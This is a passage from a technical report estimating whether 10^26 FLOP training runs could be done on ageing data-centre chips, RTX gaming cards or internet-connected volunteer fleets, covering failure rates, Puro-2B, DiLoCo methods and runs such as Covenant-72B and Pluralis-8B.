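They tested this on 98,000 H100s divided into 12 replicas. They estimate that it raises useful time from 44% to 80% and cuts the time that all the replicas stall per failure from ten minutes to about three. In the test, the stall was about three minutes when a replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The 80% estimate therefore seems to depend on two fixes that the team had not yet been able to test at full scale. Without them, useful time would be about 72%. In smaller experiments on 256 H100s, removing and returning replicas had no clear effect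 on the quality of the finished model.

With a three-minute stall every 32 minutes, the A100 fleet would lose about 9% of its time. The V100 fleet would lose almost half, because it would fail every 6.4 minutes. Keeping that loss to 10% would require stalls of less than 40 seconds, only twice as long as a normal training step in Meta's test.

The method also uses more memory, because developers can't shard the optimizer state across replicas. In the example model, with two layers on every eight chips, that means 31 GB per chip, which fits alongside the activations on an 80 GB A100 but not on a 32 GB V100. Groups of V100 replicas could share one copy of the state, but then a single fault would take the whole group offline.

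### Silent errors

Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping anything. On the run with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of 678 interruptions to numerical errors on seven servers. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Finding a faulty server took several hours to several days. Meta now has a tool that repeats the same training steps on different servers and compares the results.

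The count includes only errors that Meta noticed. Kokolis and colleagues did not study silent errors on the A100 clusters, though they say such errors rarely led to user complaints. An undetected error can spread to every replica when the replicas average their gradients.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) prevents some of these errors by storing extra bits that let a chip repair one flipped bit in a piece of data and detect two. The largest survey of gaming cards without ECC is an old one, *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (Haque and Pande, 2009). It tested the memory of more than 20,000 Nvidia cards whose owners had volunteered them for Folding@home, a distributed science project. Two thirds of the cards showed errors, even after the analysis accounted for overclocking (running a card faster than its rated speed).

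Nine other boards, one of them a gaming card, showed no errors in a controlled environment with good power supplies. The newer generation of cards in the survey also had almost ten times fewer errors than the older one. The lack of ECC is therefore not enough to predict how often a well-run fleet of gaming cards would produce errors, and the 2009 rates are weak evidence about RTX cards, which use different memory. No comparable survey of RTX cards appears to exist.

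### Ageing chips and gaming cards

A100s handle memory faults better than V100s. An A100 can replace up to 512 damaged rows of memory with spare ones, while earlier generations can take at most 64 damaged pages out of use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of 448 A100s and 400 A40s, a less powerful data-centre card, on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The newer features limited the damage from about 70% of the memory errors that ECC could detect but not repair.

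Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 58 of the 11,600 servers in a fleet of 93,000 A100s would be out of service at any moment. Cui and colleagues estimate from simulations that large jobs would need 5–20% more hardware than they use. Epoch AI puts the necessary reserve below 1%, but it assumes that replacements arrive within days, which may be optimistic for chips that are no longer made. *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the faults needed repair by the supplier.

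*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) notes that hot server rooms can cause NVLink and memory errors. Repeated heating and cooling can also loosen a GPU's contacts until the server can no longer reach it. Delta had only 31 recorded errors of that kind, but its GPUs were still fairly new.

Second-hand fleets would probably contain more bad servers. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemon nodes", servers that kept failing although they passed the usual tests. They list ageing as one possible cause, along with defects and wrong settings. Removing these servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. A buyer could do the same, but would need weeks of records to tell bad servers from those that failed by chance.

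None of this gives a failure rate for old chips. Earlier studies of V100s focused on memory errors, and there seems to be no public record of how often runs on a large V100 fleet stop, or of how A100s fare after many years of heavy use. For gaming cards, even the basic failure rate in large training runs is missing. If RTX 5090s failed as often as Meta's H100s, a run on 60,000 of them would stop every 50 minutes, or every ten minutes if their fans, power connectors and memory made them fail five times as often.

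## A 2026 language model trained on RTX 5090 gaming cards

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing published the speed, cost and layout of a complete training run on RTX 5090s. Their model, Puro-2B, has only 2 billion parameters. They wanted to show that a university group could afford to train a language model from scratch. They chose gaming cards because they were cheap, and because cost and policy kept the group from using Nvidia's latest data-centre chips.

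### The run

The team started with 24 cards and moved to 96 for the second phase, with help from an investment firm.

| | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 24 | 96 | |
| Training tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Duration | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 17.6 days |
| Card-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
| Speed per card (TFLOP/s) | 238 | 192 | |
| Cost | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

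The run took 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Multiplying the card-hours by the measured speeds gives 1.66 × 10^22, so the figures are consistent.

Puro-2B averaged 57.8% on 15 standard tests, between two small Alibaba models from 2024, Qwen2-1.5B (55.1%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7%). A cheaper version, trained on half as much text in the second phase, cost $4,370 and also beat Qwen2-1.5B. These costs cover only the card time for the final run, not data preparation, experiments, failed attempts or salaries.

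Some of the savings came from better training methods. In the second phase, the team ordered the data so that higher-quality text came later, and averaged the last six checkpoints. They estimate that an ordinary run would have cost 2.4 times as much to reach the same score. A developer could use the same methods on data-centre chips, so this part of the saving doesn't depend on gaming cards.

### Why the team used 8-bit arithmetic

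An RTX 5090 computes twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Luo and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for most of the large matrix multiplications, which made up 72% of all operations. They used 16-bit numbers for comparing tokens, and 32-bit numbers for adding up gradients and storing the optimizer state.

Their 8-bit format has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, so it covers only sizes from about 0.002 to 448, and the software has to scale values to fit. If a whole matrix shared one scaling factor, a few very large values would determine it, and ordinary values would lose precision. The team therefore used a separate factor for each run of 128 consecutive activations and each 128-by-128 square of weights. DeepSeek had already used this method at large scale for its V3 model.

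To measure the loss in quality from 8-bit arithmetic, the team trained five smaller models, with 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters, in both 8-bit and 16-bit. The 8-bit models made slightly larger prediction errors, a gap that about 2% more compute would close. The largest model trained 1.36 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so 8-bit arithmetic saved about a quarter of the card-hours for the same quality. These tests used 20 tokens per parameter and Puro-2B used about 700, so applying this estimate to Puro-2B assumes that the loss in quality does not grow in a longer run.

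The RTX 5090 also supports 4-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 1,676 TFLOP/s, four times its 8-bit speed. The team did not use 4-bit arithmetic for Puro-2B. SB 53 counts operations at any precision, so a developer who could train a large model in 4-bit would need far fewer cards to reach the threshold.

### How they divided the model, and why larger clusters ran slower

Luo and colleagues used only data and pipeline parallelism because the cards' links were too slow for tensor parallelism. They ran 12 replicas of two cards each in the first phase, then 24 replicas of four. They put the cards of each pipeline close together in one server, so only the gradients had to cross the network.

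The model's last step, which calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, takes as much computation as several ordinary layers. The team therefore gave the last card in each four-card pipeline one layer plus this step, and the other three cards nine layers each.

The batch stayed at 6.3 million tokens when the cluster grew from 24 cards to 96. With four times as many cards, each update should have taken 3.2 seconds instead of 12.9, but it took about 4.1. The speed per card fell by 19%.

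The longer pipelines explain about a third of this drop. In the first phase, each replica sent 64 small batches through two stages, so a simple schedule would leave the cards idle 1.5% of the time. In the second, it sent 32 through four stages, which would raise the idle time to 8.6%. Luo and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to averaging the gradients, which takes a larger share of each step when the step is shorter.

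### Operations per dollar

The team compared the RTX 5090 with three other Nvidia chips. The H200 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and more memory. The RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card from the same generation as the RTX 5090, with 96 GB of memory. The last two columns give operations per dollar at dense peak speed, in units of 10^18.

| Chip | Price per hour | 16-bit operations per dollar | 8-bit operations per dollar |
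|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | $1.79 | 0.63 | none |
| H200 | $4.00 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.89 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.31 | 2.43 | 4.87 |

By this measure, an RTX 5090 is about 2.7 times as cost-effective as an H200 in either format, and almost four times as cost-effective as an A100 in 16-bit.

But the prices are not strictly comparable. The A100, H200 and RTX PRO 6000 prices come from a public rental site in August 2026, so they include the owner's profit and allow for hours when nobody rents the chip. Luo and colleagues found no widely available public rental market for the RTX 5090, so they spread the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years. This gave 12,000 yuan ($1,763) per month for a server with eight cards, or about $106,000 over the five years. Some private providers confirmed similar rental prices.

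The RTX 5090 would keep its lead in peak speed per dollar even if it cost much more. It would match the H200 at $0.85 an hour and the A100 at $1.20.

Puro-2B's training achieved about 2.4 × 10^18 useful operations per dollar. At 40% utilisation, the usual planning figure, an A100 at the price in the table would achieve a tenth of that, and an H200 would achieve between a seventh and a third, depending on the number format. The RTX 5090's advantage would shrink for a larger model, because the cards would spend more time exchanging data.

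### Memory and links

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model would fill an RTX 5090's 32 GB before the card stored any activations. With the same compute and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the team could have trained a model with 12 billion parameters. They chose a much smaller one partly because of the limits of the cards' memory and the links between cards.

Software can get around the memory limit. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a program that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 16 GB gaming card, or a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, at about 50% utilisation. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training models of more than 100 billion parameters on one GPU by using the server's main memory, and includes tests of smaller models on an RTX 3090. But fitting a model onto a card does not make the card faster. At Puro-2B's speed, one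 RTX 5090 would need about 200 years to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens.

The links between cards are a harder problem. Besides leaving out NVLink, Nvidia blocks gaming cards from sending data directly to one another over PCIe or to the network, so the data has to go through main memory. Luo and colleagues measured speeds both with and without this detour.

| Measurement | Through main memory | Direct |
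|---|---|---|
| One card to another, one way | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Between two cards, both directions added | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Combining results across eight cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| Combining results across four cards on the same CPU | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| Combining results across 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

Direct transfers also cut the delay between two cards from 14.3 to 0.4 microseconds. The same training method works without direct transfers, but more slowly. These measurements cover only the links between cards, so they do not show how much longer the Puro-2B run would have taken without direct transfers.

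Even the direct speeds are far below an A100's 600 GB per second over NVLink. Eight RTX 5090s share a network card that is attached to only one of the server's two CPUs, so data from half of the GPUs has to cross from one CPU to the other before reaching it.

### Nvidia's licence

Nvidia also restricts gaming cards by contract. Nvidia's *Driver License Agreement* (2025) states that its software for GeForce cards, which include the RTX series, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The agreement covers only cards the user owns, and prohibits commercial hosting and bypassing the software's technical limits. A user who breaks any of these terms automatically loses the right to use the driver. An earlier Nvidia licence also banned data centre use, except for blockchain processing.

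The agreement does not define a data centre, so it is unclear whether a few servers in a university laboratory would count, but a fleet of 60,000 cards clearly would. The licence is a serious obstacle for a large American company, which Nvidia could easily sue or refuse to supply. It would matter less to a developer outside the reach of American courts, or to one already breaking other rules to get chips.

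### Larger models on RTX 4090s

Two years before Puro-2B, gaming cards did badly with larger models. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed short tests on different chips and estimated how long it would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models.

| Model | Eight RTX 3090s | Eight A100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 19 days | 6 days | 3 |
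| 1 billion | 30 days | 9 days | 3 |
| 2.8 billion | 177 days | 35 days | 5 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,250 days | 77 days | 16 |

An A100's 16-bit peak is 4.4 times that of an RTX 3090. With the largest model, the gap was almost four times as wide, which suggests that limited memory and slow links took up most of the 3090s' time. Khandelwal and colleagues tested only widely available software and left out methods that would need extensive reprogramming.

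Specialised software has since closed much of the gap. In *MEPipe*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 64 RTX 4090s with 32 A100s on versions of Meta's Llama 2. Their system splits each passage of text into slices that move through the pipeline one after another. It also starts the backward pass early, so each card can discard activations sooner. Using four slices per passage cut peak activation memory by more than 70%.

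| Model | Step time, 64 RTX 4090s | Speed per card (TFLOP/s) | Step time, 32 A100s | Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2 s | 112 | 3.2 s | 220 |
| 13 billion | 5.9 s | 116 | 6.1 s | 221 |
| 34 billion | 17.0 s | 102 | 16.2 s | 214 |

Two RTX 4090s therefore did the work of one A100, roughly in line with their peak speeds. Sun and colleagues accumulated sums in 32-bit precision to match the A100s' training accuracy, which halves the RTX 4090's speed. They report 35% utilisation for the 13-billion-parameter model, measured against the card's peak speed with lower-precision sums. Against its peak with 32-bit sums, utilisation was 70%. The A100s also reached about 70%, more than in larger clusters, where chips are harder to keep busy.

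If an RTX 4090 could sustain 116 TFLOP/s in a much larger run, 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 100,000 cards, compared with 175,000 at 40% utilisation. But speed had already begun to fall at 34 billion parameters, when each card had only about 5 GB left for activations and the system had to cut each passage into 16 slices.

A server with eight RTX 4090s cost about $30,000 in October 2024, and one with eight A100s cost $150,000. Sun and colleagues needed twice as many RTX 4090 servers for the same work, so the hardware cost about 40% as much. The RTX 4090 servers used more than twice as much electricity, but at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would take about 24 years to cancel out the savings on hardware. This estimate leaves out cooling and building space.

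### Training from main memory with RoundPipe

RoundPipe, which keeps a model in main memory and lets any card work on any part of it, appears to narrow the gap further. Yibin Luo and colleagues, a separate group at Tsinghua, used it to fine-tune models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on eight RTX 4090s. RoundPipe ran 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing systems on the same cards.

On gaming cards, RoundPipe reached at least 76% of the speed of existing systems on eight A800s, but this comparison probably overstates the cards' relative performance. With 32-bit sums, an RTX 4090's peak speed is only 53% of an A800's, so the existing systems were probably using the A800s well below their capacity. RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as those systems on the A800s themselves. The ratio of two RTX 4090s to one A100 from Sun and colleagues is a better guide for planning.

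The price difference outweighs the slower speed. The RTX 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16, so at 76% of the speed, the gaming cards would train on each token for about 37% of the price. With RoundPipe on both servers, the RTX 4090s were still cheaper for every model tested. The RTX 4090 price is $0.29 per card per hour, close to the estimate of $0.31 for the RTX 5090.

RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of main memory per parameter. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took at least 650 GB of the server's 800 GB. The group also fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but they trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which takes much less memory than training the whole model.

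The 0.91-trillion-parameter example model for a 10^26 FLOP run would need about 18 TB of main memory, as much as 23 such servers have. RoundPipe also requires each layer to fit on one card. In the example model, a layer's 16-bit weights and gradients take 31.6 GB, more memory than an RTX 4090 has. Yibin Luo and colleagues describe two ways to extend the system to several servers but have not tested either.

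### From Puro-2B to 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 6,000 times as much compute as Puro-2B's, and the example model has about 450 times as many parameters. The 96-card cluster would need 172 years to complete the run and 17 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

More cards would shorten the run, but the developer could not use Puro-2B's layout unchanged. Without tensor parallelism, each card must hold at least one whole layer. That layer's weights and gradients would take up 31.6 GB, nearly filling an RTX 5090 and leaving no room for activations.

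A smaller model trained on more text would fit. With 0.29 trillion parameters and a width of 16,384, it would have 3.2 billion parameters per layer, and one layer's weights and gradients would take up about 13 GB. But in a 100-day run with a batch of 11 million tokens, each step can last only 1.7 seconds. Averaging the gradients over Puro-2B's network would take about 2 seconds, even if every link ran at full speed. The developer would need to install faster connections or allow more time for the run.

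The developer could instead divide each layer of the example model among several cards, and the measured link speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this would slow training. With one 2,048-token passage at a time, eight RTX 5090s need about 63 milliseconds for the arithmetic in one layer. Exchanging the results at 27.3 GB per second adds 27 milliseconds, or 43%. Groups of four cards on the same CPU would lose only about 11%, but each card would have less spare memory, so they would have to recompute all the activations, which lengthens training by another 30–40%.

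A 100-day run would need roughly 90,000 RTX 5090s instead of the 60,000 implied by Puro-2B's speed. Without direct transfers between cards, it would need about 107,000. These estimates leave out hardware failures and the inefficiency of a very large cluster.

Nobody has tested the estimates on anything close to 90,000 cards. The largest cluster in these studies had 96. Luo and colleagues say that a larger model or cluster would need a new design for memory and communication, and that the RTX 5090's memory could become a bottleneck.

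Sun and colleagues tried to imitate larger clusters by keeping their 64 RTX 4090s but cutting the batch size, so that each card had as little work per step as it would in a cluster of 512, 1,024 or 2,048. This tests whether the pipeline stays busy when each card has little work, but not whether thousands of servers can exchange gradients quickly enough. They also estimated that a cluster of 1,000 RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to failures, but they based this on A100 failure rates.

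Even a run of 10^25 FLOP would need around 6,000 RTX 5090s for 100 days at Puro-2B's speed per card, more than 60 times as many as the team used. Training a model of at least 30 billion parameters on about 1,000 cards would provide much better evidence, because it would show how often gaming cards fail under constant load and how much they slow down when gradients have to cross a large network.

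## Covenant-72B and other models trained over the internet

The 96 gaming cards that trained Puro-2B were in one place and shared a fast network. Several groups have trained larger models on chips in different places, connected over the internet. The largest known example is Covenant-72B, a language model published in March 2026. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 210 times as large.

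Ordinary data parallelism sends too much data for internet connections, so groups that train models this way use methods that send far less. Their choice of method determines which chips they can use.

### How replicas train with little communication

Most of the runs build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as two nested loops. All the replicas start from the same weights. Each one then takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data, called inner steps, without contacting the others. At the end of the round, the replicas compare notes:

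average change = average over replicas of (starting weights − replica's new weights)

new shared weights = starting weights − α × average change

The second line is the outer step. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes forward and gives a better model. Every replica starts the next round from the new weights. With 100 inner steps per round, the replicas exchange data once every 100 steps instead of at every step, as in ordinary training.

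Developers can also compress each exchange. Covenant-72B used a variant called SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so each block takes 896 bits. Sending the full block as 32-bit numbers would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Each replica stores whatever it did not send and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes, so small changes in a consistent direction add up and are eventually sent.

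A third saving comes from sending data while the chips are still calculating. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time. The replicas continue training during each exchange and apply the combined fragment a few steps late. Splitting the model also spreads the traffic evenly, so the links don't have to carry the whole model at once.

### Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1

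*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips one generation newer than the H100. At 16 bytes per parameter, a replica of the model takes about 1.15 TB of memory, while eight RTX 5090s have only 256 GB in total.

Participants registered on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewarded them for useful work. A validator program tested their updates on small samples of text and combined at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and the validator used 16.9. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out. Each participant had eight B200s, so about 135 contributed to the model at a time.

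Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The paper reports this for connections limited to 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, but those speeds look too low to produce that result. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes, so the chips would compute only about 62% of the time. The reported time would fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of about 4 Gbit/s, which few homes have.

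Covenant-72B is roughly as good as data-centre models of similar size from a few years earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took 1.8 times as much compute. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 84.3% against 80.6%. The two models were trained on different data, so the scores don't show how much the low-communication method reduced quality.

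The company Prime Intellect also used data-centre hardware to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in 2024. Approved contributors supplied up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers took 100 inner steps per round and sent updates as 8-bit numbers. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the chips computed 82% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the run at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as an Alibaba model trained with similar compute at around the same time.

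### Pipelines for cards that cannot hold the model

A single gaming card cannot hold a full copy of a large model, so its owner cannot join a DiLoCo run alone. Pipeline parallelism solves this, but in an ordinary pipeline one missing card stops all the cards after it.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having several machines serve each stage of the pipeline. Small programs that need no GPU route the text through the stages and send more work to the faster machines. If a machine fails, the program sends its work to another one at the same stage. Machines also move from stages with spare capacity to stages that have fallen behind, and a machine that joins a stage downloads the current weights from the others there. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one machine.

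Ryabinin and colleagues also point out that slow links matter less for wide models, which need less bandwidth per operation. They trained a billion-parameter model on T4s, which are small data-centre cards, over connections slower than 200 Mbit/s.

Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, has since used a similar design with gaming cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's public run of May and June 2026, which produced the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and reduced the traffic in two ways.

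The first concerns the data passed between stages. An ordinary model of this width represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a passage of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 Mbit, which would take over three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. Pluralis built the layers so that everything they add to a token's representation can be described with about 51 numbers. The next stage can reconstruct the rest exactly, and the transfer takes about 0.03 seconds.

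The second concerns machines serving the same stage, which train separately and average 5% of their weights every 20 steps, covering all the weights every 400 steps. The averaging happens in the background. When the result arrives, each machine applies only the difference between the average and the weights it had sent, so it keeps the progress it made in the meantime.

The run lasted 40 days and used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. Contributors supplied 330 machines, about 60 of which took part at a time, and machines left 607 times. Of the 330, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, 22% had an L40S, which is a data-centre card, and the rest had workstation cards.

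Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Its machines ran all of the first and last stages, which had 30% of the fleet's peak speed, and it ran four more machines in each of the five stages in between. The average speed of the machines in the first and last stages matches that of the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. If the other 20 machines had the same card, Pluralis provided more than half of the fleet's peak speed. The public run therefore doesn't show that volunteers could have trained the model alone.

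The fleet sustained about 24% utilisation, or 63% of the efficiency of a comparable H100 cluster. The contributors were in the middle stages, where GPUs were busy less than half the time. The model learned almost as well as a reference model trained in one cluster. Both used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison measures only the effect of unreliable machines and connections.

The table compares the three runs.

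| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware at one time | up to 112 H100s | up to 160 B200s, at eight per participant | about 60 contributors' cards and 44 of Pluralis's machines |
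| Who could join | approved contributors | anyone with eight B200s | anyone with an accepted card and a fast enough connection |
| 10^26 FLOP is larger by a factor of | 1,700 | 210 | 3,200 |

Of the three, only Pluralis-8B used gaming cards. In an older, much smaller run, volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken a server with eight V100s more than three months, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). Each volunteer held the whole model, so it had to be small.

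### What is lost by adding replicas

When replicas train separately, their weights diverge, and averaging them does not fully correct for this. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one, two, four and eight replicas, exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table shows the change in prediction error compared with ordinary data parallelism.

| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
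|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million parameters | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Even these small percentage differences take a lot of extra compute to make up, because prediction error falls slowly as compute increases. Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much for the same result. If each further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much as one.

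That estimate is a rough extrapolation from eight replicas to 10,000. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives an even larger penalty, about nine times. But the formula assumes the same percentage loss for models of every size, whereas in their measurements the loss shrank as models grew. They also found that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of replicas. With 10,000 replicas, it would be about 23 times larger, so each replica would process only about a 400th as much text per step as a single replica training alone.

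A 10^26 FLOP run could not have 10,000 replicas on old chips, because 93,000 A100s can hold only about 500 replicas of the 0.91-trillion-parameter example model. It would be more sensible to treat each data centre as one replica and use ordinary training methods inside it.

If a developer spread those A100s over 16 sites, each site would have about 5,800. With SparseLoCo's compression, each site's update would be 25 GB. In a 100-day run, 30 steps would take about 156 seconds, and exchanging the updates over 100 Gbit/s connections would take another 32 seconds. The chips would compute about 83% of the time, or 94% if the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps. If either estimate of the losses holds for 16 replicas, the run would still legally count as 10^26 FLOP, but the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run of 5 or 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

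In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 100 inner steps per round needed 34 Gbit/s between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Data centres can get connections that fast, but Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at only 60 Mbit/s.

### Mixed chips and lost sites

In the original DiLoCo, replicas have to wait for the slowest one at the end of every round, so a failed site holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google removed this delay. Each replica sends its updates to a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program can continue once one replica has sent its update, but it waits for more if there is spare time. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text. A replica that comes back after a failure copies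 the current state and rejoins.

The team tested this with replicas on two kinds of TPU, Google's AI chip. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of random variation. When every replica had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The new method raised this to 100%, and the model's scores stayed about the same. Without the short wait for late replicas, the scores fell sharply.

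A fleet of V100s and A100s would have a much wider range of speeds. The developer could compensate by putting more chips in the replicas that use slower ones, as the team partly did to allow for differences in memory. The team also tried adding replicas for part of a run, to simulate borrowing idle chips at night. Using four times as many replicas for half of the work cut training time by 38%.

In a simulated fleet of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed every 26 seconds. Training with eight replicas spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that continues without the failed parts. With 150,000 chips and a failure every three and a half minutes, the figures were 98% and 88%.

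A fleet of 470,000 V100s that restarted as a whole after each failure could lose most of its time to failures. Dividing it into independent replicas would remove most of that loss if each replica could recover as quickly as in Google's simulation, which assumed tens of seconds. Meta's largest fleet sometimes needed ten minutes. Google's experiments also used only data-centre chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters.

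### How far existing networks are from 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, was the largest active network for training models over the internet, at 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP would take three and a half years.

The published settings of Covenant-72B imply a much lower speed than Epoch AI estimated. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so 20 participants together did about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's estimate would require about 5,600 TFLOP/s from each of 160 B200s, five times as much as Nvidia measured on its newer GB300s. At that speed, the model could have been trained in six days, whereas the settings imply about 80. Unless Templar had many more chips than Covenant-72B used, Epoch AI's estimate is about ten times too high.

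The table also includes the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far. The times exclude all losses, such as those from adding replicas.

| Network | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B's fleet | 9 × 10^15 | 36 years | 360 years | 3,600 years |
| Covenant-72B with 20 participants | 8 × 10^16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
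| Templar, as Epoch AI estimated it | 9 × 10^17 | 4 months | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 7 weeks | 16 months | 13 years |

Folding@home's volunteers simulated how proteins move. That work is much easier to split into separate pieces than language model training, so a training network with the same hardware would be slower.

Generating text for reinforcement learning is closer to that kind of work. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines around the world to generate answers for training a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the answers took about four times as much compute as training on them. But reinforcement learning can begin only once someone has trained a base model.

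No training run over the internet larger than Covenant-72B appears to have been published since March 2026. Pluralis-8B, the most recent internet-trained model found, used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

### Whether the networks could grow

Epoch AI concludes that training a frontier model over the internet is probably technically feasible. Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1 and adds methods that others have already tried. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, and so 64 times as much compute. Sending data while training continues could quadruple that compute. Together, these methods would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, past the EU's threshold, without faster connections. Nobody has tested all of them together at that scale.

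Avraham and colleagues are more optimistic about the role of small cards. They argue that large models suit pipelines over the internet, for the reason Ryabinin and colleagues gave. They add that as models grow, the time available for averaging weights grows as fast as the amount of data to average, so averaging doesn't need a faster connection either. Delay also matters less when each stage has more arithmetic to do.

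They acknowledge that machines joining the run take longer to download a larger stage, and that a card's memory limits how many layers it can hold. A larger model therefore needs more stages, and each extra stage adds another trip across the internet.

The number of machines per stage is another limit, and probably the most serious one for a 10^26 FLOP run. A 0.29-trillion-parameter model could be split into about 90 stages of one layer each, with each stage small enough for an RTX 5090. At Pluralis's utilisation, finishing in a year would take about 63,000 cards, or 700 per stage. Pluralis had about 16 per stage and chose not to add more to its slowest stage because the extra copies might drift apart and slow the learning.

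Epoch AI sees a different obstacle in getting enough people to contribute. The compute used in the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing so fast. Based on the size of Folding@home and of Bitcoin, whose mining equipment cost about $30 billion, it estimates that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It does not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

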